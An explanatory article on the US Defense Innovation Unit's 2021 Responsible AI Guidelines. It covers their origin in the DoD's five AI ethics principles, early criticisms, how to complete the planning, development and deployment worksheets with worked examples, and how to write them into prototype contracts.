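# The Defense Innovation Unit's Responsible AI Guidelines

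## What the guidelines are and who has to use them

The Responsible AI Guidelines are a set of questions for people who build or buy AI for the US military through the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). DIU, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces through prototype contracts, published the guidelines in November 2021. They consist of a report, plus one flowchart and one worksheet each for planning, development and deployment. According to DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, the vendor, the military organization that wants the system, and the DIU program manager running the project must all address the questions. The guidelines are meant to apply the Department of Defense's five AI ethical principles to individual projects (officials in 2026 also call the department the Department of War). The department calls this whole effort Responsible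 AI.

After the department adopted its principles in February 2020, companies working on DIU programs wanted to know what the principles obliged them to do, and DIU needed a document that would answer them. Jared Dunnmon, then technical director of DIU's AI and machine learning portfolio, told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap" between stating the principles and turning them into concrete actions on a program.

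### The five principles

The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, which spent 15 months on them. They apply in combat and outside it. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the official wording, which comes to this:

- Responsible: department personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for developing, deploying and using AI.
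- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias in its AI to a minimum.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how developers made it and of how it operates, with methods, data sources and design documents that an auditor can examine.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
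- Governable: the department designs AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it keeps the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

All five principles are commitments the department makes about its own people and systems. They don't mention contractors, who do most of the design work on a DIU project. The first principle also calls for "appropriate" judgment and the third for "appropriate" understanding, without giving a way to measure either. A company building a model to predict when an engine part will fail could agree with every line and still not know how much bias testing to pay for, or who should have the authority to shut the model down.

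The adopted text is in places looser than the version the Defense Innovation Board recommended. The Board's *AI Principles* said human beings should remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the department's version omits outcomes. The Board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, while the adopted principle says "minimize" and doesn't mention harm. The Board's governability principle singled out "escalatory" behavior as a reason to disengage a system, and the department dropped that word. The Board also warned that one principle may override another in some contexts. The five adopted sentences don't rank the principles, so a project team has to settle any conflicts itself.

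In the slide presentation *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, Smith (2022), one of the researchers who helped DIU, starts from the position that every AI system has some bias, because people collect data and build systems for particular reasons. Some of that bias is deliberate and useful. On this view, a vendor that agrees to the equitable principle still has to identify the biases it intends and look for any others, because it cannot satisfy the principle by declaring its model free of bias.

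### How DIU buys technology

DIU was founded in 2015, and the way it buys explains why it faced the question early. Dunnmon described the process to Federal News Network. DIU and a military partner identify a need and publish a brief solicitation describing it. Both established defense contractors and companies new to defense work bid. DIU narrows the field, a step it calls down-selection, and aims to have the chosen companies under contract within months. It then helps manage a prototype project lasting one to two years. If the prototype meets the partner's success criteria, the department can buy it at scale.

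The contract that makes this possible is an other transaction agreement, which is flexible and falls outside most of the normal procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021), a law firm's note to its clients, describes its main commercial feature, which is that a successful prototype may lead directly to a production contract with the same company, without a new competition. This makes the prototype stage unusually important, because without a second tender, a rival or new evaluators have no chance to notice that the team misjudged the data or forgot a group of users.

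Most of the AI companies that DIU works with are new to doing business with the federal government, according to DIU statements reported by Crowell & Moring. They are generally willing to work with DIU because its process resembles a commercial sale. A software firm on its first government project usually lacks the specialist staff that a large defense contractor has to interpret Pentagon documents, so a list of five abstract commitments is of little use to it. Many of these firms had also thought about AI ethics for their civilian customers. Dunnmon considered this an advantage because DIU could test an approach on live projects and get informed criticism.

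### Drafting and release

DIU began the work in March 2020, a month after the department adopted the principles. Members of its AI and machine learning portfolio wrote the guidelines with researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Dunnmon led DIU's technical work on AI, and Bryce Goodman, whom IAPP's *Department of Defense issues responsible AI guidelines* identifies as a DIU adviser, was a co-author. The Carnegie Mellon researchers were Carol Smith, a senior scientist who studies how people and machines interact, and Alexandrea Van Deusen, an assistant design researcher. Both discussed the project in a podcast from the Software Engineering Institute (2022). Two of the four specialized in how people use systems, which may partly explain why the guidelines are a set of worksheets for people to fill in together.

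According to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, the department's own news story, the team spent 18 months on research, consultation and trials. It consulted companies, academics, government officials and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which coordinated AI across the department at the time, and tested drafts on DIU projects. One vendor that gave feedback was Quantifind, a software company whose co-founder John Stockton said the guidelines could speed up adoption by exposing serious problems early. Quantifind was a DIU contractor at the time, so his endorsement is more useful as a user's report than as a neutral opinion.

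DIU released the 33-page *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice* on 15 November 2021. It includes case studies of two DIU projects. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* describes them as a healthcare project with technology from Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic, and a project to counter foreign malign influence.

FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* reported that JAIC had missed a mid-October deadline for department-wide guidance on applying the principles, and had lost its chief of responsible AI, Alka Patel, at about the same time. JAIC was now promising the guidance for 15 December. So DIU's document was the first detailed guidance of its kind in defense procurement, and JAIC's spokeswoman treated it as an example of the "bottom-up execution" her office wanted to encourage.

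A DIU spokesperson called the guidelines "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). In his radio interview, Dunnmon presented them as guidelines drawn from DIU's experience with private companies and "not as DoD policy." Both descriptions can be true, because the worksheets specify what a team should examine but DIU cannot make policy for the department.

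### Who the guidelines cover

The guidelines apply only to DIU's own acquisitions, which FedScoop noted are a small fraction of military procurement. A company selling AI to the Army through an ordinary contract had no duty to use the worksheets. Some early coverage implied a wider scope. *MIT Technology Review* wrote on 16 November 2021 that DIU would require outside developers to use the guidelines when building AI for the military, whether for a human resources system or for target recognition, and IAPP's summary repeated the requirement without limiting it to DIU. Within DIU, no type of application is exempt, but the guidelines are program recommendations without the status of law, and a vendor's obligation depends on its contract.

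The first projects to use the guidelines covered predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis. These are mostly support functions, unlike the weapons that dominated public debate about military AI.

DIU put the report and the worksheets on its public website, hoping that people outside its own contracts would read them. Goodman told *MIT Technology Review* that DIU had given the guidelines to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Department of Transportation, and was talking to ethics groups in the Department of Justice, the General Services Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. None of those agencies had to adopt them. DIU is also a small office, and its detailed guidance did not settle practice across the Pentagon. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026)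 covers a congressional watchdog report which found that, even in 2026, Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

### The first criticisms

The guidelines appeared in 2021, three years after the best-known dispute between the Pentagon and the technology industry. In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, a military effort to analyze surveillance video with AI. Thousands protested, about a dozen resigned, and protesters wrote to the company's leaders that Google "should not be in the business of war." According to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018), Google's leaders announced that they would let the contract lapse in 2019, and then published principles ruling out AI for weapons. The project continued with other suppliers, including Amazon and Microsoft.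 Google had not stopped all work with the department, and by 2021 it was a technology provider in DIU's healthcare case study. Still, the department needed the cooperation of companies whose staff might refuse to work with it, and *MIT Technology Review* presented the guidelines as an attempt to repair trust.

One early complaint was about whom the military had consulted. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead the Google protests and by 2021 was faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, was named as one of the critics consulted. A spokesperson for the institute said that Whittaker had met officials only once, to raise concerns about the direction of the work, and that calling this consultation "could be read as a form of ethics-washing." Input's *The military assures us a lot of thought goes into building killer robots* took this as evidence that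 DIU had misrepresented how it made its guidelines.

That account confuses DIU's drafting of the guidelines with the Defense Innovation Board's earlier study for the five principles, which included the disputed consultation. The Board held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in early 2019 and published a list of participants. Whittaker is not on it, though several people who attended asked the Board to withhold their names. The list includes a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with a note that participants do not necessarily endorse the result. The note weakens the charge that the Board claimed the critics' approval, but it does not address the institute's underlying complaint that briefly hearing dissenters during a long process changes little. If that complaint is sound, it counts against the principles and only indirectly against the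 worksheets DIU built on them.

The other main criticism was that the guidelines contain nothing about autonomous weapons, which some ethicists and campaigners want governments to ban. Input mocked the idea of asking a company to assess the likelihood and magnitude of harm from a product built to inflict harm. The gap is real, because the equitable and governable principles deal with unintended bias, consequences and behavior. A weapon that hits exactly what its operators meant it to hit raises no difficulty under either principle. Whether anyone should build it is a question for the law of war and for the department's separate directive on autonomy in weapons, which DIU, as a buying office, could not rewrite.

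Goodman replied, in an *MIT Technology Review* interview that VentureBeat summarized, that the guidelines were never meant as a cure-all. They could not, for instance, reliably fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm in every case. VentureBeat added that bias can also enter when researchers decide how to frame a task, before anyone works with the data. Goodman's concession about technical limits is fair, but it does little to answer people who object to autonomous weapons as such.

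One provision of the guidelines bears on their objection. As quoted by FedScoop, it accepts that some proposed national security systems may have "no route to responsible deployment," and it treats abandoning such a system as an acceptable outcome. The wording indicates that a team is supposed to reach that decision by working through the guidelines, although VentureBeat reported the provision as meaning that the guidelines might not apply to such systems. The decision rests, however, with a vendor that wants the contract, a military partner that asked for the system and a DIU program manager whose office exists to get commercial technology into use.

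## Completing the planning, development and deployment worksheets

Each of the three worksheets covers one stage of a project. Perez, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, writes that officials and contractors design a system to solve a given problem during planning, repeatedly write and evaluate its code during development, and use it on the real problem during deployment. According to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, contractors have to answer the questions for one stage satisfactorily before they go on to the next.

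A vendor may finish planning with a known weakness on the worksheet, because satisfying a question does not always mean solving the problem behind it. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wrote in its 2022 review that a successful process identifies and documents issues, whether or not anyone has resolved them. Answers should still be detailed enough to judge. In a number of cases, vendors' first responses were so short that DIU could not tell whether the program complied. DIU found that harms modeling and plans for handling errors may need extensive answers, while the choice of metrics needs a more concise one.

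The partner knows how its people do the job now and who depends on the result, while the vendor knows where its training data came from and how its model behaves in tests. A worksheet that the vendor fills in alone will therefore tend to be weak on current practice and on the people outside the project. Dunnmon gave a related reason for having worksheets when he told Federal News Network that two organizations can interpret the same request differently and talk past each other.

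### Planning: the task, the data and the people

Dunnmon's list of planning questions begins with the task, the system's input and output, and the benchmark for measuring performance, including the baseline, which is the measured performance of the current method. He wanted "crisp" answers here because a team must be able to describe the current method before it can measure what AI would add and decide whether the rest of the work is worth doing. The partner should supply the task and the baseline, and the vendor should turn them into inputs, outputs and a metric. The reliable principle requires explicit, well-defined uses, and these answers put them in writing so that the system can be tested within them.

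*Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (Smith, 2022) puts the question of whether a problem suits AI at the start of a project, along with what improvements the team expects and how it will recognize them.

The data questions, which serve the traceable principle, cover the data's source and provenance and why the team believes the data is relevant. Training slides from the Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022) list what good dataset documentation contains, namely the data's provenance and composition, the creator's motivation and the collection method. The slides recommend two existing formats, datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models. A vendor that already keeps these documents can take most of its answer from them.

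A vendor that replies with the size of its dataset has not shown that the data is relevant. DIU's 2021 report, as quoted by FedScoop, warns that "more data is not always better," because an algorithm trained on historical records may reproduce old biases around sex or race. Data can also be unsuitable for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Smith's slides on image recognition point out that a model trained on unrepresentative or incomplete pictures is unlikely to recognize the images it receives in use.

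Dunnmon also wanted "a concentrated effort" to identify stakeholders and end users. The partner has to lead this effort because a vendor may never meet the people affected by the system's output. Identifying them supports the equitable principle, because a team can look for bias against a group only if it knows to consider that group. It also supports the responsible principle by showing which personnel will exercise judgment when they use the system.

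The table gives weak and sufficient answers for an invented project, in which a helicopter squadron wants to predict when hydraulic pumps will fail.

| Planning question | Weak answer | Sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task, input and output | "AI will improve maintenance." | Each morning the system uses vibration readings and repair logs to list the pumps most likely to fail within 50 flying hours. The maintenance chief decides which ones to replace. |
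| Metric and baseline | "The model is highly accurate." | Mechanics now replace every pump at 500 hours, and 40 pumps failed before that point last year. The system must reduce those failures without increasing replacements. |
| Source and relevance of data | "We hold two million records." | The logs cover three years at two coastal bases. They show when mechanics replaced a pump but not whether it was faulty, so the vendor will inspect 200 removed pumps. |
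| Users and other affected people | "The maintenance team." | The maintenance chief, the mechanics, the flight crews, and patients who depend on the helicopters for medical evacuation. |
| Harms | "A human will check the results." | A missed fault could cause a crash, so mechanics will keep the 500-hour limit during the trial. False alarms could ground helicopters needlessly, so the chief will track grounded hours every week. |

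If the mechanics in this example replace every pump on schedule, a model trained on their repair logs may learn the schedule and nothing about faults. It would then score well against the logs but be useless to the squadron. A question about relevance gives the team a reason to check for this before training a model.

### Harms modeling

Harms modeling means listing whom the system could hurt and how, how severe and likely each harm is, and what would prevent it. Crowell & Moring notes that the guidelines cover prevention both before the team builds the system and after deployment. A full answer therefore includes a design measure and an operating measure for each serious harm. Harms modeling most directly serves the governable principle, which calls for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences.

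All three parties should do this work together. According to DIU's 2022 review, the risk assessment in the planning stage is meant to give team members a common understanding of the risks. Even a thorough list does not do that if the vendor writes it alone.

Smith's slides offer a practical way to begin. The team speculates about misuse and abuse as well as intended use, looks for the most severe consequences, and considers the perspective of people in frequently marginalized groups. For each unwanted consequence, the team decides who can report it and to whom, whether someone can turn the system off, whom that person would notify, and what would happen after the shutdown. The effects of a shutdown are easy to forget. If a hospital has reassigned the staff who used to do a job by hand, switching off the software that replaced them also causes harm.

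Weak answers often rely on a promise that a person will check the output. Smith distinguishes calibrated trust, which matches what a system can do, from trust that exceeds the system's abilities and may lead to misuse. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct results may stop looking closely. A sufficient answer describes what the reviewer sees and how much time they have, and confirms that they can overrule the system. In her slides, Smith also calls for significant decisions to be explainable, appealable and reversible.

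DIU's review sets no numerical threshold at which a harm becomes unacceptable. Two program managers could read the same list of harms and decide differently, so the written reasons for a decision matter as much as the list.

Dunnmon offered his planning questions as examples, and they don't include a named owner for the system or a procedure for rolling it back, which means returning to an earlier version or to the old way of working. A team still has good reason to settle both during planning, because the department has committed to being able to switch off systems that misbehave. Tradewind AI's *Responsibility flows questionnaire* does include rollback procedures and the person who decides to use them. It is part of a later Pentagon toolkit that the Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* describes as building on DIU's worksheets. A strong answer about who is responsible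 gives a post, its holder's authority and a deputy. "The program office" would be a weak answer because it doesn't identify whom to call at night.

### The x-ray case

DIU's healthcare case study is the clearest published example of the questions changing what a team did. According to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, working through the guidelines led the team to see that its x-ray system could keep people with some rare conditions from getting critical care, so the team tested the model on groups of scans that show uncommon conditions.

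An overall accuracy figure can hide this danger. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans, 50 of which show a rare condition, and it misses all 50 but reads the other 9,950 correctly. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it identifies, is zero. A worksheet answer about metrics for a medical system therefore needs to include the sensitivity for each condition that matters, alongside any overall score.

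The baseline also matters here. If doctors working without the model would have found 45 of those 50 patients, a hospital that relied on the model would do worse for this group, even if the model made fewer mistakes overall. The team needs both doctors and the vendor to see this problem, because doctors know which uncommon conditions are urgent and the vendor knows how few examples of each its training data contains.

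Testing rare conditions separately is difficult because few test scans show them. If there are only five such scans and the model finds all five, the result is weak evidence, since a model that detects only 55% of these cases would still find all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If it finds 50 out of 50, we can rule out detection rates much below 94% by the same reasoning. A sufficient answer therefore gives the number of rare cases in the test along with the percentage.

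The published account of the case describes the tests but not their results. Testing alone doesn't protect anyone, because if the model does badly on a rare class, the team still has to collect more examples, narrow the system's permitted use or send those scans to a doctor.

### The option to stop

The planning answers may also show that a team should not build the system. DIU's 2021 report accepts this outcome when there is no responsible way to deploy it. FedScoop interpreted this to mean that DIU's usual tolerance for risk does not extend to ethics.

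Several answers can lead a team to that point. It may find no relevant data and no lawful way to collect any. It may identify a severe harm that neither a design change nor a human check would prevent. Or the partner may be unable to describe its current performance, so nobody could tell whether the new system was an improvement. Finding this out during planning wastes the least effort, because the vendor has not yet built the prototype and the partner has not yet reorganized its work around it.

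Dunnmon told Federal News Network that this does happen, though for a more ordinary reason. Some people looked at what it takes to maintain an AI system and were not sure it was worth the effort, and DIU told them they might be right. He contrasted this with a task such as reading a billion documents, which no person could do, so maintaining an AI system for it may well be worth the effort.

His example concerns cost. The provision is harder to follow when a system works and is affordable for the partner but would still do unacceptable harm. Dunnmon described no such case in the interview. A program manager who wants stopping to be a real option can ask the vendor and the partner, before work begins, which findings would make them stop. If they cannot name any, the harms section of their worksheet is probably a formality.

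### Development: manipulation, changes and audits

*Ethics for an Automated Army* says that during development, contractors must explain how they will prevent data manipulation, decide who is responsible for changes to the system's capabilities, and describe how they will monitor and audit the system. VentureBeat adds that developers must address the effects of flawed data. The vendor answers most of the questions at this stage because it controls the code and the test results.

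Manipulation can be deliberate or accidental, and it can affect a model's outputs as well as its data. In the hypothetical pump project, an intruder might alter vibration readings to hide a fault, or a tired mechanic might corrupt the same records without meaning harm by entering a standard value to close a job quickly. "All data is encrypted" is a weak answer because encryption would not stop the mechanic, who has permission to enter data. A better answer lists who can change the data, the model and the results, explains how the team would notice an improper change, and names the person responsible for the plan. Such an answer supports the reliable principle, which covers security as well as safety and effectiveness.

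The team should assume that some of the data will be flawed and measure how the flaws affect the system. For the pumps, the vendor could remove the readings from one sensor, or mislabel a known share of the repair records, and report how many more failures the system then misses.

Responsibility for changes matters because a model's behavior can change after retraining even when the software around it looks the same. The worksheet's answer about who is responsible serves both the responsible and the traceable principles. Tradewind AI's questionnaire is a useful guide to what that answer should contain. It covers whether the designated person can authorize corrections, can see the system's inputs, outputs and evaluation metrics, and has arranged for a successor. A worksheet can name someone who doesn't meet these conditions, such as a project manager who signs off on each new version without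 access to the test results and so cannot really certify it.

Monitoring is routine measurement while the system is in use, whereas an audit is a separate examination of the system and its records. Both depend on decisions the vendor makes during development, because the software must be built to keep the records they need. A sufficient plan states which measurements the team will take, how long it will keep the records, and who from the government or another outside body may examine them. Such a plan supports the traceable principle, which requires methods, data sources and design documents to be open to audit.

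Some vendors worry that their answers will give away trade secrets. DIU's review describes one that hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias, because the explanation might reveal commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. DIU replied that source code was neither necessary nor sufficient to answer the question, and asked for a description of the metrics the company used in training and deployment. Such metrics are also more useful for applying the equitable principle, because a program manager can learn more from error rates for different groups than from source code.

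Quantifind drew two technical lessons from its project. One was to weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases and irregular results they can introduce. The other was to keep measuring the performance of both each model and the whole system. Measuring the whole system is necessary because errors accumulate across models. For example, a system might use one model to find names in a text, another to match each name to a person, and a third to rate the risk that person poses. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A vendor that reports only the three 95% scores gives the partner the wrong impression of the system's overall accuracy, even though each score is correct.

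### Deployment: repeated checks

The deployment worksheet applies for as long as the system is in use. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes continuous assessments to ensure that the data remains valid, the system operates as planned, and the team documents any harm the system causes. FedScoop lists continuous validation and functional testing among the steps in DIU's report. Dunnmon's version included asking whether the environment has changed so much that the assumptions behind the model no longer hold.

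Drift is a change in incoming data or operating conditions that makes a model less accurate. Suppose the hypothetical pump system caught 32 of 40 failures at the coastal bases where it was trained, and the squadron then moves to a desert, where sand wears the pumps differently. If it now catches 18 of 40, its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 45%. Functional testing, which checks that the system still does its job in operation, might not reveal this if testers check only that a list of pumps appears each morning. The team also has to compare the list with what happened to the pumps.

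That comparison becomes harder once people act on the system's advice. If mechanics replace every pump on the list, they never see which ones would have failed, so they can't tell a correct warning from a false alarm. The squadron can address this by inspecting the pumps it removes. Without such inspections, a vendor that reports a fall in failures may be counting false alarms as failures prevented.

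The task can change even when the data doesn't. A commander might start using the morning list to choose helicopters for the longest flights, although the team tested it only as a guide to replacing parts. Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit* also includes a check that the task specification remains valid. The partner has to answer whether the task has changed, because the vendor may not know about a new use of its product. The reliable principle covers testing within defined uses, so the team has to return to the planning questions for a new use.

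VentureBeat describes harms assessments and quality control as the main ways to confirm that new data has not degraded performance. To renew the harms assessment, the team takes the list from planning and adds what has happened since, including harms that nobody predicted. Flight crews and mechanics will usually notice those harms before the vendor does, and if they have no way to report them, an empty incident record is weak evidence of safety. The answer should therefore explain how they report a problem and who must respond.

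The most tempting weak answer in this worksheet is probably "The vendor will monitor the system continuously", which omits what will be measured, how often, and what will happen if the results are poor. For the pumps, a sufficient answer might commit the squadron to calculating each month the share of failures caught, and the maintenance chief to returning to fixed replacement dates if that share falls below 70%. The governable principle depends on such commitments, because the power to switch a system off is of little use if nobody has decided what would justify it.

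## Running the process in a contract

A vendor that promises on a worksheet to measure its model's errors every month is bound to do so only if its contract requires it. Eleven vendors with active Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) prototypes piloted the guidelines in 2022. DIU's review of that year is the main source on how the worksheets fit into a contract.

### Legal status

DIU treats the guidelines as program recommendations, and no particular statute defines compliance, although press reports such as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon issues artificial intelligence (AI) ethics guidelines to safeguard access* (2021) made them sound mandatory. A contract can still require a company to comply, and the company usually shows that it has done so by completing a worksheet that DIU accepts. Some companies in the pilot were unsure of the guidelines' legal status and spent unnecessary time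 sorting it out with their lawyers.

A program manager's acceptance can't add a duty to the contract. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), the office's current procedure for soliciting bids, only an Agreements Officer can enter into or change a binding agreement for the government. The practical solution Dunnmon gave FedScoop in 2021 is to write the guidelines into the statement of work (the contract's list of tasks and deliverables) and its milestones.

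Milestones need careful wording because DIU can be satisfied with a worksheet while problems remain unsolved. DIU wants vendors to disclose weaknesses without fearing legal or contractual consequences. If payment depends on a worksheet showing no serious risks, the vendor has a reason to omit them. A better milestone would require full answers that list every known weakness and the person responsible for it. DIU recommended safeguards for vendors that disclose problems, but its review contains no sample contract clause.

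Under the current procedure, officials can declare a prototype complete if it met the key technical goals, satisfied the agreed success metrics or produced a particularly favorable result. Any one of these is enough to allow a production contract. If the partner wants to delay production until the worksheet is answered, the agreement should make answering it a condition of completion.

### Asking for a strategy and pricing the work

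DIU recommends asking for a Responsible AI strategy in the request for proposals, so that a company with a good one has an advantage when DIU shortlists companies. A request for the strategy can easily come too late. DIU's current procedure has three rounds: a brief of about five pages, a pitch and a full proposal. DIU sends its formal request for a proposal only to companies it has already selected for a possible award, and by then a strategy can have little effect on who wins.

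The announcement that opens the competition is the place to ask about Responsible AI. The standard criteria for judging a brief are its relevance, the originality of its approach and its technical merit. They do not mention Responsible AI, but officials may add criteria for a particular project if they post them in the announcement.

Officials can't ask for much in the brief because they have many proposals to read. Each solicitation in fiscal year 2022 drew 45 on average, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023). A paragraph on the main risk and how the company would measure it is probably enough, with more detail at the pitch, when officials may request extra written material. In the hypothetical pump project, a bidder that warned that repair logs may reflect the replacement schedule, and explained how it would check, would have shown DIU that it understood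 the problem, while restating the five principles would have told DIU very little.

Companies give a rough price at the pitch and a total price in the full proposal, which also contains the statement of work. DIU wants the statement of work to include a Responsible AI plan with responsibilities, timelines and costs, agreed before the project starts. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also treats the contracting stage as a critical opportunity, because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove and who is accountable for failures. The study recommends that governments tell suppliers what error rates, documentation and testing they expect. DIU's guidelines leave such figures to each project, so the statement of work is a sensible place to record them.

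DIU roughly estimates that each worksheet takes 2 to 6 hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three. The estimate excludes meetings to review the answers, and DIU warned that the time varies considerably with a project's risk, so a dangerous system could take far longer. The deployment questions also recur, and a team that answered them every quarter for a year would spend 8 to 24 hours on that worksheet.

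These are small amounts of time for a DIU project. In fiscal 2022 the office awarded 81 prototype contracts worth $204.8 million, an average of about $2.5 million each. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, 18 hours would cost $5,400, or about 0.2% of the average contract. Yet DIU called the demand on staff "considerable", even though it had tried to keep the guidelines light. Both are plausible, since filling in a form takes much less time than running the tests needed to answer it well, and a budget that covers only the form will be too small.

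### Experts and trade secrets

Each project in the pilot had a DIU program manager and a DIU technical expert, supported by a separate team of technical and ethics specialists. Successful projects relied on the vendor's engineers to complete the documents. DIU found that projects tended to go best when a technical expert led the Responsible AI work and called on others as needed, while the program manager coordinated. It also helped to tell the vendor to choose a technical person as its contact for the worksheets.

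DIU concluded that a program needs access to both kinds of expertise, though not always a full-time Responsible AI specialist. It considered itself fortunate to have such people and called their expertise "integral" to the results. The pilot is therefore a poor guide to how a military office would fare if it downloaded the same worksheets but had nobody to judge the answers.

Confidentiality also needs attention before the vendor starts writing. DIU reassured the vendor that was unwilling to describe its bias checks partly by promising to keep its answers confidential and to get the company's permission before sharing them, unless the law required disclosure. DIU advised others to request only data directly relevant to compliance.

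The agreement should contain that promise. DIU's current procedure protects bids as confidential, but the government may use the data in a winning bid to the extent that both sides agree. Agreements with payments above $5 million must also let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the records. A vendor should know this before it describes its weaknesses in writing.

### Reviewing the answers

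To avoid one-line answers, DIU advised program managers and their technical experts to say at the outset how much effort they expect and, where possible, to provide examples. DIU also published a training workshop about an imaginary drone pizza-delivery service, with its own planning worksheet and a facilitator guide.

A reviewer should check that the answers would still be useful after something goes wrong. In *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), a Brookings Institution panel discussion, Dunnmon imagined a commander who deploys a system knowing it will fail 10% of the time. When it fails, the team can check its records to see whether anyone foresaw that kind of failure. If someone did, the team may need to revise its estimate of the failure's frequency or severity, or it may decide that the system is still better than the alternative. If nobody did, the team has to rethink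 the risk assessment itself.

This works only if someone reads the records. Heather Roff, the main author of the Defense Innovation Board's work on the principles, told the same panel that people in the military don't read documentation very often. She wanted teams to share their findings widely so that others would not repeat the work. A program manager could also open each project meeting with the worksheet's unresolved items.

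Roff raised the harder problem that an office whose mission is rapid acquisition may drift toward "deploy, deploy, deploy" without enough thought about training, trust or how the military will use the system. DIU's annual report defines success as getting commercial capabilities into service members' hands, and it highlights 17 moves from prototype to production in fiscal 2022. Requiring someone outside the project to approve the answers would be a reasonable safeguard for high-risk systems, but DIU doesn't propose this in its review.

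### Matching effort to risk

The projects in the pilot varied greatly in risk, and DIU had no systematic way to decide how much review each one needed. The planning worksheet includes a risk assessment, but teams complete it during the review, too late to decide how extensive the review should be. DIU asked for a short screening tool, probably from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

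Britain had the same problem, and Michael Gibson of the UK Ministry of Defence told the Brookings panel that his department was developing thresholds to show where extra scrutiny would be most valuable. Without such thresholds, a program manager has to judge roughly how much scrutiny a system needs before agreeing on the price, because a system that helps choose targets should not get the same 18 hours as one that sorts invoices.

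### Monitoring after deployment

The most serious weaknesses the pilot exposed were in monitoring. The Department of Defense often had neither the people nor the tools to check a vendor's performance, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring deployed models. These gaps undermine the deployment worksheet, which depends on continued measurement.

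Most vendors that reached deployment were slow or reluctant to share their machine learning operations strategy, meaning how they update, run and monitor their models, unless the government specifically required it. Vendors also often gave low priority to tools for observing a model and explaining its outputs, because these were hard to add to existing systems or the vendor lacked staff. DIU proposed that the department learn early how each vendor operates and centrally provide the tools to any company that has none. DIU was already working with the Navy to buy some. The simplest way to obtain the operations strategy is to make it a deliverable in the contract.

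The money at stake grows quickly after the prototype. The annual report describes an AI project by the company Accrete to find foreign adversaries' investments. The prototype award was worth $1.9 million, and the five-year production agreement that followed in September 2022 had a ceiling of $23.6 million, about 12 times as much. A partner that hasn't budgeted for monitoring by then may be committing to a much larger system that it cannot check.

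DIU also wanted technical standards for audits and training for the staff who would conduct them. Vendors were using the development worksheet to prepare for third-party audits, although to DIU's knowledge nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited a deployed AI system. The department had also not told vendors which outside standards to follow, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology and several other bodies had published competing ones.

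### The Quantifind project

Quantifind provides the fullest vendor account, which covers its project on foreign malign influence. The system uses public and commercial data to help analysts track international criminals and their networks. It builds a knowledge graph, a map of people and organizations and the connections between them.

Dunnmon described what appears to be the same project to the Brookings panel, without naming the company. Some models find names in documents, and others detect relationships described in a sentence, such as one person having invested in another's company. There may be hundreds of models, so the team also needs a metric for the whole system, such as how many known cases analysts find using the system and how quickly.

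On the question about affected people, Dunnmon counted as stakeholders the analysts and anyone else an investigation might affect, because an error could draw in an innocent person. One safeguard was to show the analyst the document behind each connection, so that the analyst could decide whether to believe it. The project had not reached deployment in January 2022, so his account covers the team's plans for monitoring and rollback but has no results from use.

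Quantifind judged the process favorably. It valued the question-and-answer format because it let both sides raise known problems early and "get them on the table". Its co-founder Stockton said in Vergun's story for the department's news service that the work had also strengthened the company's internal controls and helped it outside government. As a DIU contractor, though, Quantifind had an interest in praising the process. It also wrote that the guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices, and took this as validation. The overlap suggests that the questions are sensible, but makes it harder to tell what the worksheets changed.

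### How good the evidence is

DIU wrote the guidelines, ran the pilot and reviewed the results itself. Its criticisms are therefore more credible than its praise, since an office has little reason to make up problems such as missing budgets and audits. The pilot had no comparison group of similar projects without the worksheets. DIU also did not publish how many systems vendors changed or abandoned because of a worksheet answer, or how many vendors completed all three stages.

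The size of the pilot is hard to interpret as well. DIU made 41 awards in its AI portfolio between June 2016 and September 2022, so 11 vendors in one year is a lot for the office. But DIU didn't say how many other AI projects were active in 2022 or how it chose these vendors. If the most willing companies took part, the results would look better than they would across the whole portfolio.

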